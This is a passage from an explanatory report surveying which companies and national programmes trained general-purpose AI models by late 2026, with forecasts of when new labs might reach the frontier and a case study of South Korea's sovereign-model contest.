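Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceX in April 2026. It said it had been "bottlenecked by compute" and would use the Colossus data centre of xAI, SpaceX's AI business. Cursor later said the two companies were training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times the total compute.

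Grok 4.5 followed on 8 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that SpaceX's AI business, by then called SpaceXAI, was promoting it for programming and agents' work more than as a chatbot for consumers. The two companies had trained it together, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* calls it "the first we've built for more than software engineering". (The announcement leaves open whether this was the larger model that Cursor had promised.)

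The training data included trillions of tokens recording how programmers and AI agents work with code. For Composer 2.5, Cursor had chosen data to produce a programming specialist. This time the companies deliberately broadened the mixture with research papers, scientific problems and other office work. They broadened the reinforcement learning in the same way. Cursor advertised the result for data science, finance and legal work as well as programming.

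July 2026 is therefore the best date for Cursor's entry into general-purpose AI. An earlier date would require counting Composer, which Cursor intended for one trade and built on another company's general model. Cursor entered jointly with SpaceXAI, which had been training general-purpose models for years and owned the chips. Cursor contributed data, training methods and a large number of paying programmers. Under a stricter test that requires a company to have trained a general model by itself, Cursor never qualified.

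SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August, in an exchange of shares that valued Cursor at $60 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026). Cursor brought SpaceX $608 million in revenue by the end of September, a rate of well over $4 billion a year. Cursor said it still wanted to help people spend less time writing code, but now had access to enough chips for a "much larger horizon".

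Cursor was already planning to expand beyond programming. Before the deal closed, Kay reported in *Cursor Maps Out Branding, Other Changes as SpaceX Acquisition Nears* that the company was preparing a general-purpose agent, code-named "Sand", which it might sell as Grok Bot. By December, SpaceX's products included a Grok Bot for office work.

SpaceX renamed Cursor as Grok Build around the start of December, Smith (2026) reported in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*. Customers can still choose models from Anthropic and Google, although the new name suggests a product built around SpaceX's own model. OpenAI had planned to cut off access on 12 November, but AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended the deadline without giving a new date. A company that relies on another company's model can lose access to it when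 it changes owners, so Cursor had good reason to want models that nobody else could withdraw.

### Axiom Math

It is hard to tell from Axiom Math's results what model it has trained. The company, which Carina Hong founded in 2025, makes a system of cooperating AI agents that write proofs in Lean. In October 2026 it announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. The company says dozens of agents, directed by its staff, produced it in 24 days.

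Axiom did not develop Lean or its library of existing mathematics, which are free for anyone to use. The agents could run on models that Axiom trained or on models it rents, and Lean would accept the proof either way. Axiom has hired researchers who train models, including François Charton, who trained transformers to solve mathematical problems while at Meta. This suggests that Axiom trained at least some of its models, but it is not evidence that the company has pretrained a general one.

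Organising the agents was a large part of the achievement. A proof of this length has to be divided into thousands of smaller statements that fit together exactly, and an agent can easily prove something slightly different from what the next one needs.

### Physical Intelligence

Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, describes its purpose as "bringing general-purpose AI into the physical world". It wants to build one model that can control many kinds of robot and do many kinds of physical work, instead of a separate program for each machine and job.

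Physical Intelligence built its first model, π0, on PaliGemma, a small open-weight Google model of about three billion parameters that takes in pictures and text and produces text. The company added about 300 million parameters to produce movements, and trained the whole model on roughly 10,000 hours of robot recordings. These covered seven arrangements of robot arms and 68 tasks, such as folding laundry and clearing a table.

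PaliGemma provided a working knowledge of what objects look like and what people call them, but it lacked the ability to move a gripper to fold a shirt, which came from the robot recordings.

The next model, π0.5, could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. It first generated a short instruction, such as "pick up the plate", and then the movements to carry it out. Only about 2 per cent of the examples in the main stage of training showed mobile robots doing household work. The rest came from other robots, other tasks and the web, so some of what the model learned from them helped it with household work.

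This is the same sort of breadth that made language models useful, but in a different field. Physical Intelligence is a specialised company if one counts fields, because its models can't do work outside robotics, such as preparing a tax return. Tidying and folding are also only a small part of what human hands can do, and the company's robots are still far from meeting its stated goal.

### Waymo

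Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, has a much narrower aim. Its cars have to drive, and unrelated abilities would not make them drive better. But its system now includes general-purpose models.

In 2024 Waymo's researchers described EMMA, an experimental model built on Google's Gemini. It received camera images and instructions such as "turn left", and wrote the car's future positions as text. The same model could identify other vehicles and the layout of the road. EMMA could handle only a few images at a time, did not use the car's laser and radar sensors, and needed a lot of computing power, so it was not ready to drive customers.

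In a later account, from December 2025, Waymo describes a system with two parts that work together. One combines input from cameras, lasers and radar and reacts quickly. The other, a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Gemini and fine-tuned on driving, handles unusual scenes. For instance, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, the lane may be physically clear, but a driver with general knowledge would still take another route. Waymo trains large versions of its models first, then uses them to teach smaller ones that run in the car.

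Waymo has adapted Genie 3, Google DeepMind's model for generating interactive worlds, to simulate events that its cars have rarely or never encountered, such as a tornado.

Waymo is still a specialised AI company, because customers can use its AI only for transport. It has built much more than a layer of software over Gemini, which adds knowledge to one part of its driving system. Waymo has years of sensor data, its own models for perceiving and predicting traffic, and methods for testing whether the whole system is safe.

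### Character.AI

Character.AI moved in the opposite direction from Cursor, away from general-purpose AI. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper, and Daniel De Freitas founded it in 2021 after leaving Google, where they had worked on LaMDA, an early conversational model. The company trained its own large language models from the start and offered chatbots that played characters, from historical figures to ones that users invented.

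Character.AI's product was narrow only in how people used it. A model that can converse as either a physicist or a pirate needs much of the same broad knowledge as an ordinary assistant, and the founders spoke of giving everyone a personalised superintelligence. Character.AI belonged with OpenAI and Anthropic because of its founders' stated goal and the model they had trained.

In August 2024 Character.AI's founders and some of its researchers went back to Google, which also licensed the company's technology. Character.AI said that many more pretrained models were now available, and that it would use more of them and focus its own work on post-training. In 2025 its new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said the company had given up the founders' ambition to build AGI. By then it was building on other developers' open-weight models.

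Users could have missed this change because the characters were still there. Anyone classifying the company by its product would also have missed that it had stopped doing the work that made it a builder of general-purpose AI. The change made economic sense, because pretraining a competitive model was becoming more expensive each year while free models were becoming good enough for entertainment.

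### General-model companies in coding, biology and medicine

The companies that train general models have also moved into specialist trades. In programming, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex compete with Cursor. Claude Code runs on the same Claude models that customers use for everything else. OpenAI has at times made separate versions of its models for programming, but their advantage could be brief. In the Cursor Research Team's tests, the general GPT-5.4 beat the slightly older GPT-5.3 Codex on all three measures, by about two to five points.

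Companies that build general models have taken two approaches to biology. Anthropic's Claude for Life Sciences, from 2025, connects a general model to scientific databases and laboratory software and gives it instructions for common analyses. OpenAI, working with the company Retro Biosciences, made a specialised model called GPT-4b micro. OpenAI started with a small version of GPT-4o and trained it further, mostly on protein sequences, to redesign proteins that turn ordinary cells into stem cells. Google similarly adapted its general Gemma models for medical text and images to make MedGemma, an open-weight model.

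MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that Microsoft's researchers described in June 2025, directs general-purpose models. The name stands for "Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator". The system is not itself a specialised model, though its name resembles those of the MAI models that Microsoft trains.

MAI-DxO starts with a short description of a patient and has a language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible illnesses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading explanation, one watches the cost, and one checks the others' work. The panel then asks a question, orders a test or commits to a diagnosis. In the experiment, a separate language model held the full case file and released only the information the panel requested.

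The researchers tested MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Using OpenAI's o3, it was right in about 80 per cent of them and ordered tests costing roughly $2,400 per case. Without the panel, o3 was right in nearly 79 per cent, at a cost of about $7,850 per case. A more expensive version that combined several panels' conclusions reached 85.5 per cent. Experienced general doctors were right in 20 per cent, but worked without colleagues, reference books or internet searches.

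At the cheaper setting, the panel added about one percentage point to o3's accuracy and cut the cost of testing by more than two thirds. OpenAI had not built o3 for medicine, but the model already contained most of the medical knowledge. Microsoft largely got it to order less testing and compare possible diagnoses more carefully.

The researchers also tried the panel with models from Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek. It generally improved the models' diagnoses, and weaker models gained more. A specialised model could not be moved from one company's weights to another's in this way. Microsoft does train general-purpose models, but MAI-DxO is not evidence of that, because a hospital software firm with no model of its own could have built it.

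## Laboratories founded since 2024 by well-known researchers

Investors have put about $19 billion into eight startups that well-known AI researchers have founded since 2024. Two of them, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI, have released general-purpose models that anyone can try. Outsiders have to judge the other six mostly by their plans and their founders' records.

Much of what is known about these neolabs' finances comes from *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, a comparison of six of them by the forecasting company FutureSearch. It leaves out Mirendil and Noeri.

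| Laboratory | Founders | Raised | Technical bet | Stated goal | Released by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross, Daniel Levy | About $8 billion | A very small team with a lot of computing power | "one product: a safe superintelligence" | Nothing |
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati and others | At least $2 billion | General models that customers can adapt | AI that people can work with more naturally | Tinker, four Inkling models |
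| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin, Ioannis Antonoglou | About $4.6 billion | Large open-weight models | To be America's open frontier laboratory | Beam 1.0 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | $1.1 billion | Learning from experience instead of human data | AGI by a new route | Nothing |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | $1.03 billion | World models | Machines that understand the physical world | Research papers |
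| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le, Oriol Vinyals | $1.2 billion | AI agents that run experiments | To automate research in science and engineering | Nothing public |
| Mirendil | Behnam Neyshabur, Harsh Mehta, Shayan Salehian, Tara Rezaei | $1.2 billion | AI agents that do a laboratory's engineering | To let tiny teams do frontier AI research | An account of one pretraining run |
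| Noeri | Yejin Choi, Carlos Guestrin | $110 million | Systems that tune themselves to each task | AI that keeps improving on the job | A reported research result |

### Thinking Machines and Reflection AI

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) calls the lab's $2 billion seed round (a startup's first large investment) a record. The company earns money from Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models. Fortune (2026) reported that the hedge fund Bridgewater uses Tinker to make models better at financial tasks.

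In July 2026 Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters that uses 41 billion of them for each token. By the usual formula for training compute, a model like this passes the EU's threshold for general-purpose AI after training on about 400 billion tokens. Moonshot used nearly 40 times as many for Kimi K2. Inkling also handles images and sound. The company has therefore almost certainly trained a general-purpose model by the EU's standard, and by most others.

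Thinking Machines' model, Inkling, is well behind the leading models. Sukhareva's *Why one should not write Thinking Machines off just yet* (2026) calls it "not a strong model" but argues that the company's plan to give away a decent general model and charge for adapting it could still change how businesses build with AI. FutureSearch's *Forecasting Thinking Machines Lab's Revenue and Valuation* cites a report that the company was bringing in more than $100 million a year by September. Thinking Machines has a modest stated goal but a general model, which makes it nearly the reverse of the invented company Corvane, whose chief executive promised AGI while selling an X-ray reader.

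The company has improved the performance of its smaller models. Inkling-Small followed two weeks after Inkling and performed about as well at roughly a quarter of the size, according to *Introducing Inkling-Small* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026). Inkling 2 Small, from November, did clearly better than either, which *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) attributes to more efficient pretraining and a single large run of reinforcement learning. *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (merve, 2026) describes a fourth model that passes each token through some of its layers three times, which increases the computation it does without adding to its 26 billion parameters.

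Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left DeepMind to found Reflection AI in early 2024. They spent the first year building agents that write code. In October 2025 they raised $2 billion and presented Reflection as an American answer to DeepSeek. The company thus moved from programming to general-purpose AI, much as Cursor later did. Reflection released Beam 1.0, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, on 16 October 2026.

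Beam scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index, 16 points behind the best open-weight model at the time. One FutureSearch page also gives a score of 18, without explaining the difference. Six weeks later Amazon announced Ergo, which became the leading American open-weight model, the position Reflection had wanted.

Reflection also depends on a competitor for its computing power. It pays about $150 million a month to rent chips at SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre, and either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice. The rent alone would take about two and a half years to use up all the money Reflection has raised.

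### Safe Superintelligence and Ineffable Intelligence

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and said the company would release nothing until it had built safe superintelligence. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* found no model, product or paper from the company after more than two years. It employs roughly 50 people.

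In July 2026 Nvidia invested $5 billion in the company and gave it priority access to the next generation of Nvidia chips. Both companies say this will increase the laboratory's computing power about tenfold. Sutskever justified the deal by saying he had "research that is worthy of scaling up". He also softened his position on releases, saying even his plan would involve releasing the technology gradually.

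The company has no customers, so its staff and chips must be going almost entirely into research. That makes its stated goal more credible than it would be at a company with a large sales team. But nobody outside the company knows what kind of model the researchers are training, or whether it is any good. Nvidia presumably saw more than the public has, and it also gains a large customer for its chips.

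David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London in late 2025. He compares human data to a fossil fuel and wants AI to learn from its own experience, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess by playing against itself. The company's backers include Google, Nvidia and a British government fund. FutureSearch found that the company had released no models, papers or products by October 2026.

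Silver's method has produced some of the best specialised AI. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games against itself in a day, whereas most useful work has neither a score nor a quick simulator. A language model gets its breadth from text that people have already written, and Ineffable will need another source.

### AMI Labs

AMI Labs, in Paris, continues the work that Yann LeCun did at Meta on world models, which predict what will happen next in their surroundings. LeCun founded the company and is its executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun runs it.

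LeCun and LeBrun describe the company's relationship to language models differently. Fortune (2026) quotes LeCun as saying that systems which manipulate language are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". LeBrun calls world models and language models "complementary, not replaceable", according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*. This difference makes it harder to classify the company by its stated goals, though the problem is milder than it was at Meta when LeCun and Zuckerberg disagreed.

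Rankings of general-purpose models cannot measure AMI's progress. The Artificial Analysis index uses text questions. A program that predicts how a stack of boxes will fall cannot answer them, so it would not appear in the index, even if it let a robot do a warehouse worker's job.

FutureSearch therefore asked whether an AMI world model would beat the best language models on any widely recognised test before 2028. It put the chance at 21 per cent, and in a later estimate at 15 per cent. Researchers connected with AMI have come close to the question without settling it:

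- In October 2026 they reported that a model with only 109 million parameters had beaten Qwen2.5-72B, which is hundreds of times larger. The comparison used the researchers' own measure of how well a model's internal representations match visual ones, and this Qwen model was far from the frontier.
- That month they also improved a robot arm's success at planning its movements. They tested it on their own tasks and compared it with other robot models.

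FutureSearch counts neither result as a win, which seems right. Both are encouraging for a year-old company, but a good university laboratory might also publish similar results.

General-purpose models have become better at physical reasoning. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 87 per cent on a test of questions about physical situations, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on a set of simulated robot tasks. The description "completely helpless" is no longer accurate, although controlling a simulated robot is easier than controlling a real one in a cluttered kitchen.

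AMI's stated goal is to build human-level AI, but judged by its results it is a specialised research laboratory with no general-purpose model. That classification could become awkward if its method works, because a world model that could drive a car, assist a surgeon and run a factory machine would deserve to be called general-purpose even if it produced no text. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* mentions drones, driverless taxis and other autonomous machines as possible uses, which suggests how broad a range the company has in mind.

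### Discovery Loop and Mirendil

Jeff Dean was Google's chief scientist until August 2026, when he left with three colleagues to start Discovery Loop. One of them, Oriol Vinyals, had co-led the development of Gemini. On 2 December, Dean announced in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that the company had raised $1.2 billion. Alphabet invested, and so did LeCun and more than 200 other individuals.

Discovery Loop wants to automate the cycle of proposing an experiment, running it, studying the result and trying again. In AI research, an agent might change how a small model learns, train it, measure its errors and use the errors to choose the next change. Thousands of agents could do this at once. The company is starting with machine learning because it can apply any improvement to its own systems.

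According to its website, these systems work by "utilizing frontier AI models" (Discovery Loop), which doesn't specify whose models they are. Radical Ventures, one of the two lead investors, writes that the work will require "developing and deploying state-of-the-art models". Dean reports that agents have completed more than 5,000 cycles to improve "our models", among other things. The company therefore evidently has some models, but they could be small experimental ones or adaptations of someone else's. He also says that his staff are at least ten times as productive as people elsewhere, "based on various metrics" that he does not name.

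FutureSearch (2026) doubts that Discovery Loop belongs with the others, and asks, "Is this even an AGI company?" It sees Discovery Loop mainly as a user of frontier models. The company would use its own software to direct those models on Google's computers. FutureSearch thinks Discovery Loop will most likely succeed or fail without ever producing a frontier model.

Discovery Loop's current priority is improving machine learning, which is also what the research teams at OpenAI and Anthropic do. A system that automates this research is also a system for training models. This suggests that Discovery Loop is moving towards building general-purpose AI, though it is reasonable to doubt that. For now, it is best described as a company that uses general-purpose AI and may soon build it. If it carried out a very large pretraining run, it would count as a builder.

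Its method has wide uses, but it will probably work much better in some fields than in others. The company limits its ambitions to work with measurable outcomes. FutureSearch's *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Should Automate Chip Design First* estimates a 28 per cent chance of a recognised breakthrough in chip design by the end of 2028 if the company made that field its main focus, and a 12 per cent chance in medicines if it focused on those instead. Software can test a chip layout quickly, whereas a new drug has to go through laboratory tests and then clinical trials.

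Mirendil, which launched in June 2026, has a similar plan and has already pretrained a model. Behnam Neyshabur, its chief executive, came from Google DeepMind, and Harsh Mehta, its chief technology officer, built the first version of Anthropic's internal research platform. The company's platform, Lor, directs models from Anthropic and OpenAI as well as open-source models and Mirendil's own.

In October Mirendil disclosed that one researcher working with AI agents had pretrained Mirendil-Base from scratch in three and a half months. *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the agents wrote more than 99 per cent of the code. The computing cost less than $10 million, including the experiments and the agents' own use of models. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars.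 The significance of this comparison depends on the quality of Mirendil-Base, since pretraining a small or mediocre model has always been cheap.

### Noeri

Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, both professors at Stanford, launched Noeri in November 2026. It aims to fit a separate combination of models, tools and instructions to each task, whereas most of the companies in the table hope to build one very capable system.

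Noeri's software studies how a company works and proposes changes. A person approves each change. The software might rewrite the instructions, hand one step to a cheaper model or train a small model for that step. An insurer, for example, could use a small model to sort ordinary claims and pay for an expensive general model only for disputed ones. Without such software, Guestrin says, companies must "pay more for the best model, or settle for worse results" (Dina, 2026, *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*).

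The idea came partly from work with a team of Stanford microbiologists and immunologists who wanted cheaper ways to use OpenAI's models. Choi says that a small AI that had learned to use other models beat GPT-5 at the team's task. The result is a fair example of the method, but it covers only one task and is little evidence about today's leading models, because GPT-5 dates from 2025.

Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski make a theoretical case for this kind of system in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They give an AI system a score for a particular buyer:

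score = w₁ × capability + w₂ × trust + w₃ × affordability + w₄ × compliance

Each quality runs from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1. "Compliance" includes where the data is stored and whether the system meets local rules. In one example, a European bank gives trust a weight of 0.35 and compliance 0.30, leaving 0.35 for capability and cost together. On the assumption that people find larger models harder to audit and therefore trust them less, the score rises with a model's size up to a point and then falls, so a set of smaller, specialised models can score higher than a leading general one.

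The conclusion follows from the assumption about trust, which Baciak and colleagues do not measure, and they leave fitting the formula to real data for later. A bank might equally trust a large model more because it makes fewer mistakes. The formula is still a useful reminder that a buyer may have good reasons not to want the most capable model.

In the programming contests, OpenAI's o3 overtook a system that engineers had carefully built around an older model, and newer models could overtake Noeri's systems too. Noeri would presumably answer that its software can repeat the fitting whenever a better model comes out. This makes its business less vulnerable to progress in general models, but dependent on other companies to make them. Noeri could serve as many trades as ChatGPT does without building general-purpose AI itself.

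### FutureSearch's forecasts

FutureSearch helped write the timeline forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development. FutureSearch also forecast how much computing power and capital six of the startups would each have by the end of 2028, how many senior people each would hire from the three biggest laboratories, and when each would first have a frontier model. For each question, its software collected evidence and produced a range of answers with written reasons, then adjusted the answers using related forecasts.

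For each company, FutureSearch thinks the event is as likely to come before the middle date as after it. It gives a one-in-ten chance that the event comes before the early date, and the same chance that it comes after the late date. Computing power is given as the gigawatts of electricity that the chips would need.

| Laboratory | Early date | Median date of first frontier model | Late date | Computing power, end of 2028 | Capital raised, end of 2028 |
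|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | November 2027 | April 2031 | July 2039 | 0.29 GW | $12.5 billion |
| Reflection AI | June 2028 | October 2031 | Never | 0.12 GW | $7.6 billion |
| Thinking Machines | July 2028 | January 2032 | June 2041 | 0.9 GW | $8.8 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | August 2029 | October 2036 | Never | 0.16 GW | $4.5 billion |
| Discovery Loop | June 2029 | January 2038 | Never | 0.21 GW | $6.5 billion |
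| AMI Labs | September 2030 | June 2039 | Never | 0.028 GW | $2.6 billion |

A model counts as a frontier model if it ranks in the top five of a recognised index. For a company that does not release models, reporting and independent experts must credibly establish that its model is of that class. This second test is mainly for Safe Superintelligence, which may never put a model on a public ranking.

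This definition is demanding, partly because one company can take several of the five places. Anthropic and OpenAI held all five on the October version of the Artificial Analysis index, so even Google would not have qualified on that ranking. The standard also rises as the leading models improve, so a startup could produce a model in 2028 that was far better than anything on sale today and still not qualify.

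FutureSearch's reasons vary by company. For Discovery Loop, it considered how long other companies had taken to reach the frontier. By its count, xAI needed about 28 months and Moonshot about three years, and both were trying to build leading general models from the start. It concluded that a company with a different aim would take longer, if it reached the frontier at all.

In an earlier run, FutureSearch weighed three scenarios for AMI. It gave 60 per cent to the established companies staying well ahead, with a new method needing more than a decade to match them, 25 per cent to a rapid breakthrough, and 15 per cent to AMI turning to specialised work or failing to make its models general. These weights are judgements, and someone who shared LeCun's view of language models would choose very different ones and get a much earlier date.

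The forecasts are less precise than the months in the table suggest. Other FutureSearch pages, which seem to use an earlier run, give June 2030 for both Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, and June 2034 for Reflection. Reflection's date moved almost three years closer, even though its first model was weak. The ranges are a better guide than the medians, and they overlap so much that the order of the first three companies means very little.

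### How the forecasts compare with results so far

The startups' early progress was a little faster than FutureSearch predicted. FutureSearch expected Reflection's main model in January 2027, but Beam arrived three months earlier, at the start of the forecast range. It also expected Discovery Loop to have 20 employees besides its founders in January 2027, but the company had 39 by the beginning of December.

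In August, an investor said on a podcast that Safe Superintelligence was about to launch a model, and FutureSearch then put the chance of any release or announcement from the company in 2026 at 38 per cent. No model appeared, and FutureSearch now puts the chance at 3 per cent.

Hiring people and publishing a first model are much easier than catching up with Anthropic. The only direct evidence comes from the two companies with scores. In October the leading model on the Artificial Analysis index had 58 points and Thinking Machines' best had 26, a gap of 32. By December Thinking Machines had improved to 31, but Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 65, which widened the gap to 34.

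Two months is a short time, and Thinking Machines expects its first large batch of new Nvidia chips in early 2027. But more chips may not be enough, as FutureSearch points out that the original Inkling scored no better than Inkling-Small, which uses less than a third as many parameters per token. FutureSearch gives Thinking Machines a 14 per cent chance of entering the top ten before 2028, and Reflection a 5 per cent chance of producing the top open-weight model in the same period. Both figures look reasonable, given Beam's score and the arrival of Ergo.

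### Whether newcomers can reach the frontier

FutureSearch draws a broader conclusion from its forecasts, which is that investing in these startups amounts to betting against superintelligence. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to automate AI research, so that each generation of models helps to build the next one faster. This is called recursive self-improvement.
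2. They have far more computing power and money. The highest forecast for a newcomer in 2028 is about 0.9 gigawatts, while OpenAI's Stargate data centres are heading for about ten.
3. If self-improvement works, the companies that are already ahead will therefore pull further away.
4. A startup that reaches the frontier in the 2030s matters only if this does not happen, for example because language models stop improving.

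This is at least partly wrong about what the investors believe. FutureSearch itself reports that one of Discovery Loop's lead investors described the company's mission as building "recursively self-improving superintelligence". GV, Alphabet's venture-capital firm, has backed another new laboratory, called Recursive Superintelligence. Its founder is Richard Socher, whose interest in AGI did not qualify Salesforce for the 2020 survey. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* compares the search for the principles of intelligence to the study of aerodynamics, which let people build aircraft that fly far faster than birds. These investors expect self-improving AI and hope that a newcomer will be the one to build it.

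FutureSearch's own dates also weaken the argument against half of the laboratories on its list. It has predicted superhuman AI around 2031, and its medians for Safe Superintelligence, Reflection and Thinking Machines fall between April 2031 and January 2032. On those figures, the three have a fair chance of being at the frontier around then. The argument is much stronger against Ineffable, Discovery Loop and AMI, whose medians fall between October 2036 and June 2039.

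Investors can make money from a laboratory that never builds a frontier model. The chip company AMD agreed to pay $8.2 billion for World Labs, a world-model startup that the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li founded in 2024 (FutureSearch). Nvidia has reportedly discussed buying Reflection. An investor could therefore consider Reflection a good investment for 2027 while expecting OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2031.

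The founders mainly reply that a different method could win. LeCun argues, as FutureSearch notes, that world models need much less capital than language models. If so, AMI's tiny share of the world's chips is not a great handicap. He told Fortune (2025) that to pursue this kind of research "you have to go outside the Valley". Silver thinks that learning from human text limits what a machine can discover. If either is right, the leaders are using their extra computing power on a limited method, and the newcomers' late dates reflect a measure designed for their rivals.

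In an interview that Huxiu's *Jeff Dean离开Google后首亮相* (2026) reproduces, Dean argued that a small company can now rent world-class computing power, and that a small team can concentrate on one aim without the work of coordinating a large one. He added that large companies are better placed to build infrastructure and pay for long-term research, and that the field needs both small and large companies.

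How much automated research helps a small laboratory depends largely on what limits progress in AI research. If the main shortage is skilled labour, automated researchers should help a company of 43 people enormously, and Mirendil's cheap pretraining run is an early sign of this. If the main shortage is chips, automation will most help the companies that have the most chips for experiments. Both are probably scarce, and the leaders can also use their best models before anyone else can rent them. For example, OpenAI did its October mathematics work with a model that no startup could buy.

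Newcomers have caught up before. xAI and Moonshot were both founded in 2023, and each has since had a model near the top of the rankings, although neither stayed there. Both got there by training large language models, as the leaders were already doing, and no laboratory has yet reached the frontier of general-purpose AI by another method.

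## National and multinational programmes: South Korea, Switzerland and the European Union

South Korea, Switzerland and the European Union have recently begun using public money and public supercomputers to train general-purpose models. The 2020 survey of AGI projects found no large government programme to build AGI, although public money did fund the Human Brain Project. Today's programmes have far less computing power than the leading companies, and most are not trying to build the world's most capable model.

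### Why states build models

Governments worry about depending on foreign suppliers. South Korea wanted to prepare in case American or Chinese companies suddenly raised prices or revoked licences, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility*. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reports that fears about access to foreign models sped up the country's plans for an AI model to defend critical infrastructure. Such fears are reasonable, since OpenAI planned to cut off Cursor after SpaceX bought it.

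Language is another reason for these programmes. Models learn mostly from English and a few other widely used languages, and a company has little commercial reason to improve how its models handle Romansh or Maltese. Software that splits text into tokens often breaks a sentence in a less common language into more pieces, which makes it slower and more expensive to process. This argument is strongest for small languages and weaker for Korean, whose speakers are a large enough market for the leading companies to serve well.

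Researchers also want models released with their training data and with copies from different stages of training. They need both to find out how a particular kind of text affects a model's behaviour. Companies rarely release either, even when they publish the weights.

Baciak and colleagues go further and claim that national models are "a mathematical necessity". They apply their formula for scoring AI systems to whole countries, and argue that countries with different priorities need different models. But the best model for a country may be one built elsewhere. A French ministry whose priority is keeping its documents in France could run a Chinese or American open-weight model on its own computers.

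### South Korea's contest

South Korea's science ministry launched a contest in June 2025 to build a national model with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. Fifteen groups applied. The five it picked in August were led by the cloud business of the internet company Naver, the startup Upstage, the mobile operator SK Telecom, the games company NCSoft's AI business (NC AI) and LG AI Research. The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* reports that the government would help the teams with chips, data and staff, and drop one every six months.

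The ministry announced the first results on 15 January 2026. LG ranked first, but two teams were eliminated instead of one. DigitalToday's *'From scratch' debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* reports that NC AI fell short on the benchmarks, while Naver passed them but failed the test of independence. The ministry reopened the contest to fill one place. Naver, NC AI and the internet company Kakao declined to apply. Motif Technologies, a startup the ministry had rejected the previous summer, joined in February.

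### Was Naver's model built "from scratch"?

The ministry originally required a Korean model that its developers had designed and pretrained from scratch, which ruled out fine-tuned foreign models. The model also had to be free of licensing problems with other companies. When Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung announced the results, he explained that the rule requires a team to initialise the weights (set their starting values) and then train them itself, according to the transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026).

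The dispute concerned Naver's HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, a language model that can also interpret images using an encoder, a smaller network that turns an image into numbers the language model can use. Developers found that the weights of Naver's encoder were very similar to those of an encoder from Alibaba's Qwen. Separately trained networks would not normally match this closely. Naver acknowledged that it had adopted an outside encoder, and its technical report said so too. Naver kept the encoder's weights fixed, or "frozen", while it trained the rest of the system.

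Naver called its use of the borrowed encoder a sound engineering decision. It compared the encoder to an optic nerve, which passes signals to the part that does the thinking, and argued that developers should not have to retrain a standard component that already works well. It also said it had its own vision technology. After the controversy began, it told the ministry that the encoder made up only a small part of the model. Ryu said this explanation did not affect the result because the evaluation was already over.

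Upstage and SK Telecom had also faced complaints. The ministry's experts decided that both companies had trained their own weights, and that their failure to credit other people's work properly was an ethical shortcoming.

Korean academics disagreed about the rule. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University thought the decision was predictable, because a model meant for national infrastructure should not carry a risk of technological dependence. Lee Kyung-jeon of Kyung Hee University argued that a country need not insist on building everything from scratch if it has the right and the ability to modify a model and run it independently.

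Lee Kyung-jeon's argument is stronger on supply. Alibaba could refuse to sell access to its closed models, but it cannot delete an encoder that Naver has already downloaded. A licence dispute could still cause trouble. The ministry's better argument is about skill. Ryu said that teams should not be "free-riding on someone else's training experience", and a country that always borrows the difficult parts may not learn to make them. Naver's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026) describes an encoder that the company had itself completed by June, so the elimination may have encouraged the work the ministry wanted.

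The Korean and European rules can give opposite results because the EU considers how much training a company has done, while the Korean ministry considers where the weights came from. Cursor did enough of the training behind Composer 2.5 that the EU would normally treat it as a provider, but it would fail in Korea because it started from Kimi's weights. Neither rule measures how general a model is. Naver's model was general-purpose by any ordinary standard, and the borrowed encoder affected only its independence.

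The rule was still vague when the second round began. Participants told DigitalToday that they were making design decisions without knowing exactly which uses of open-source components would count against them.

### The second round

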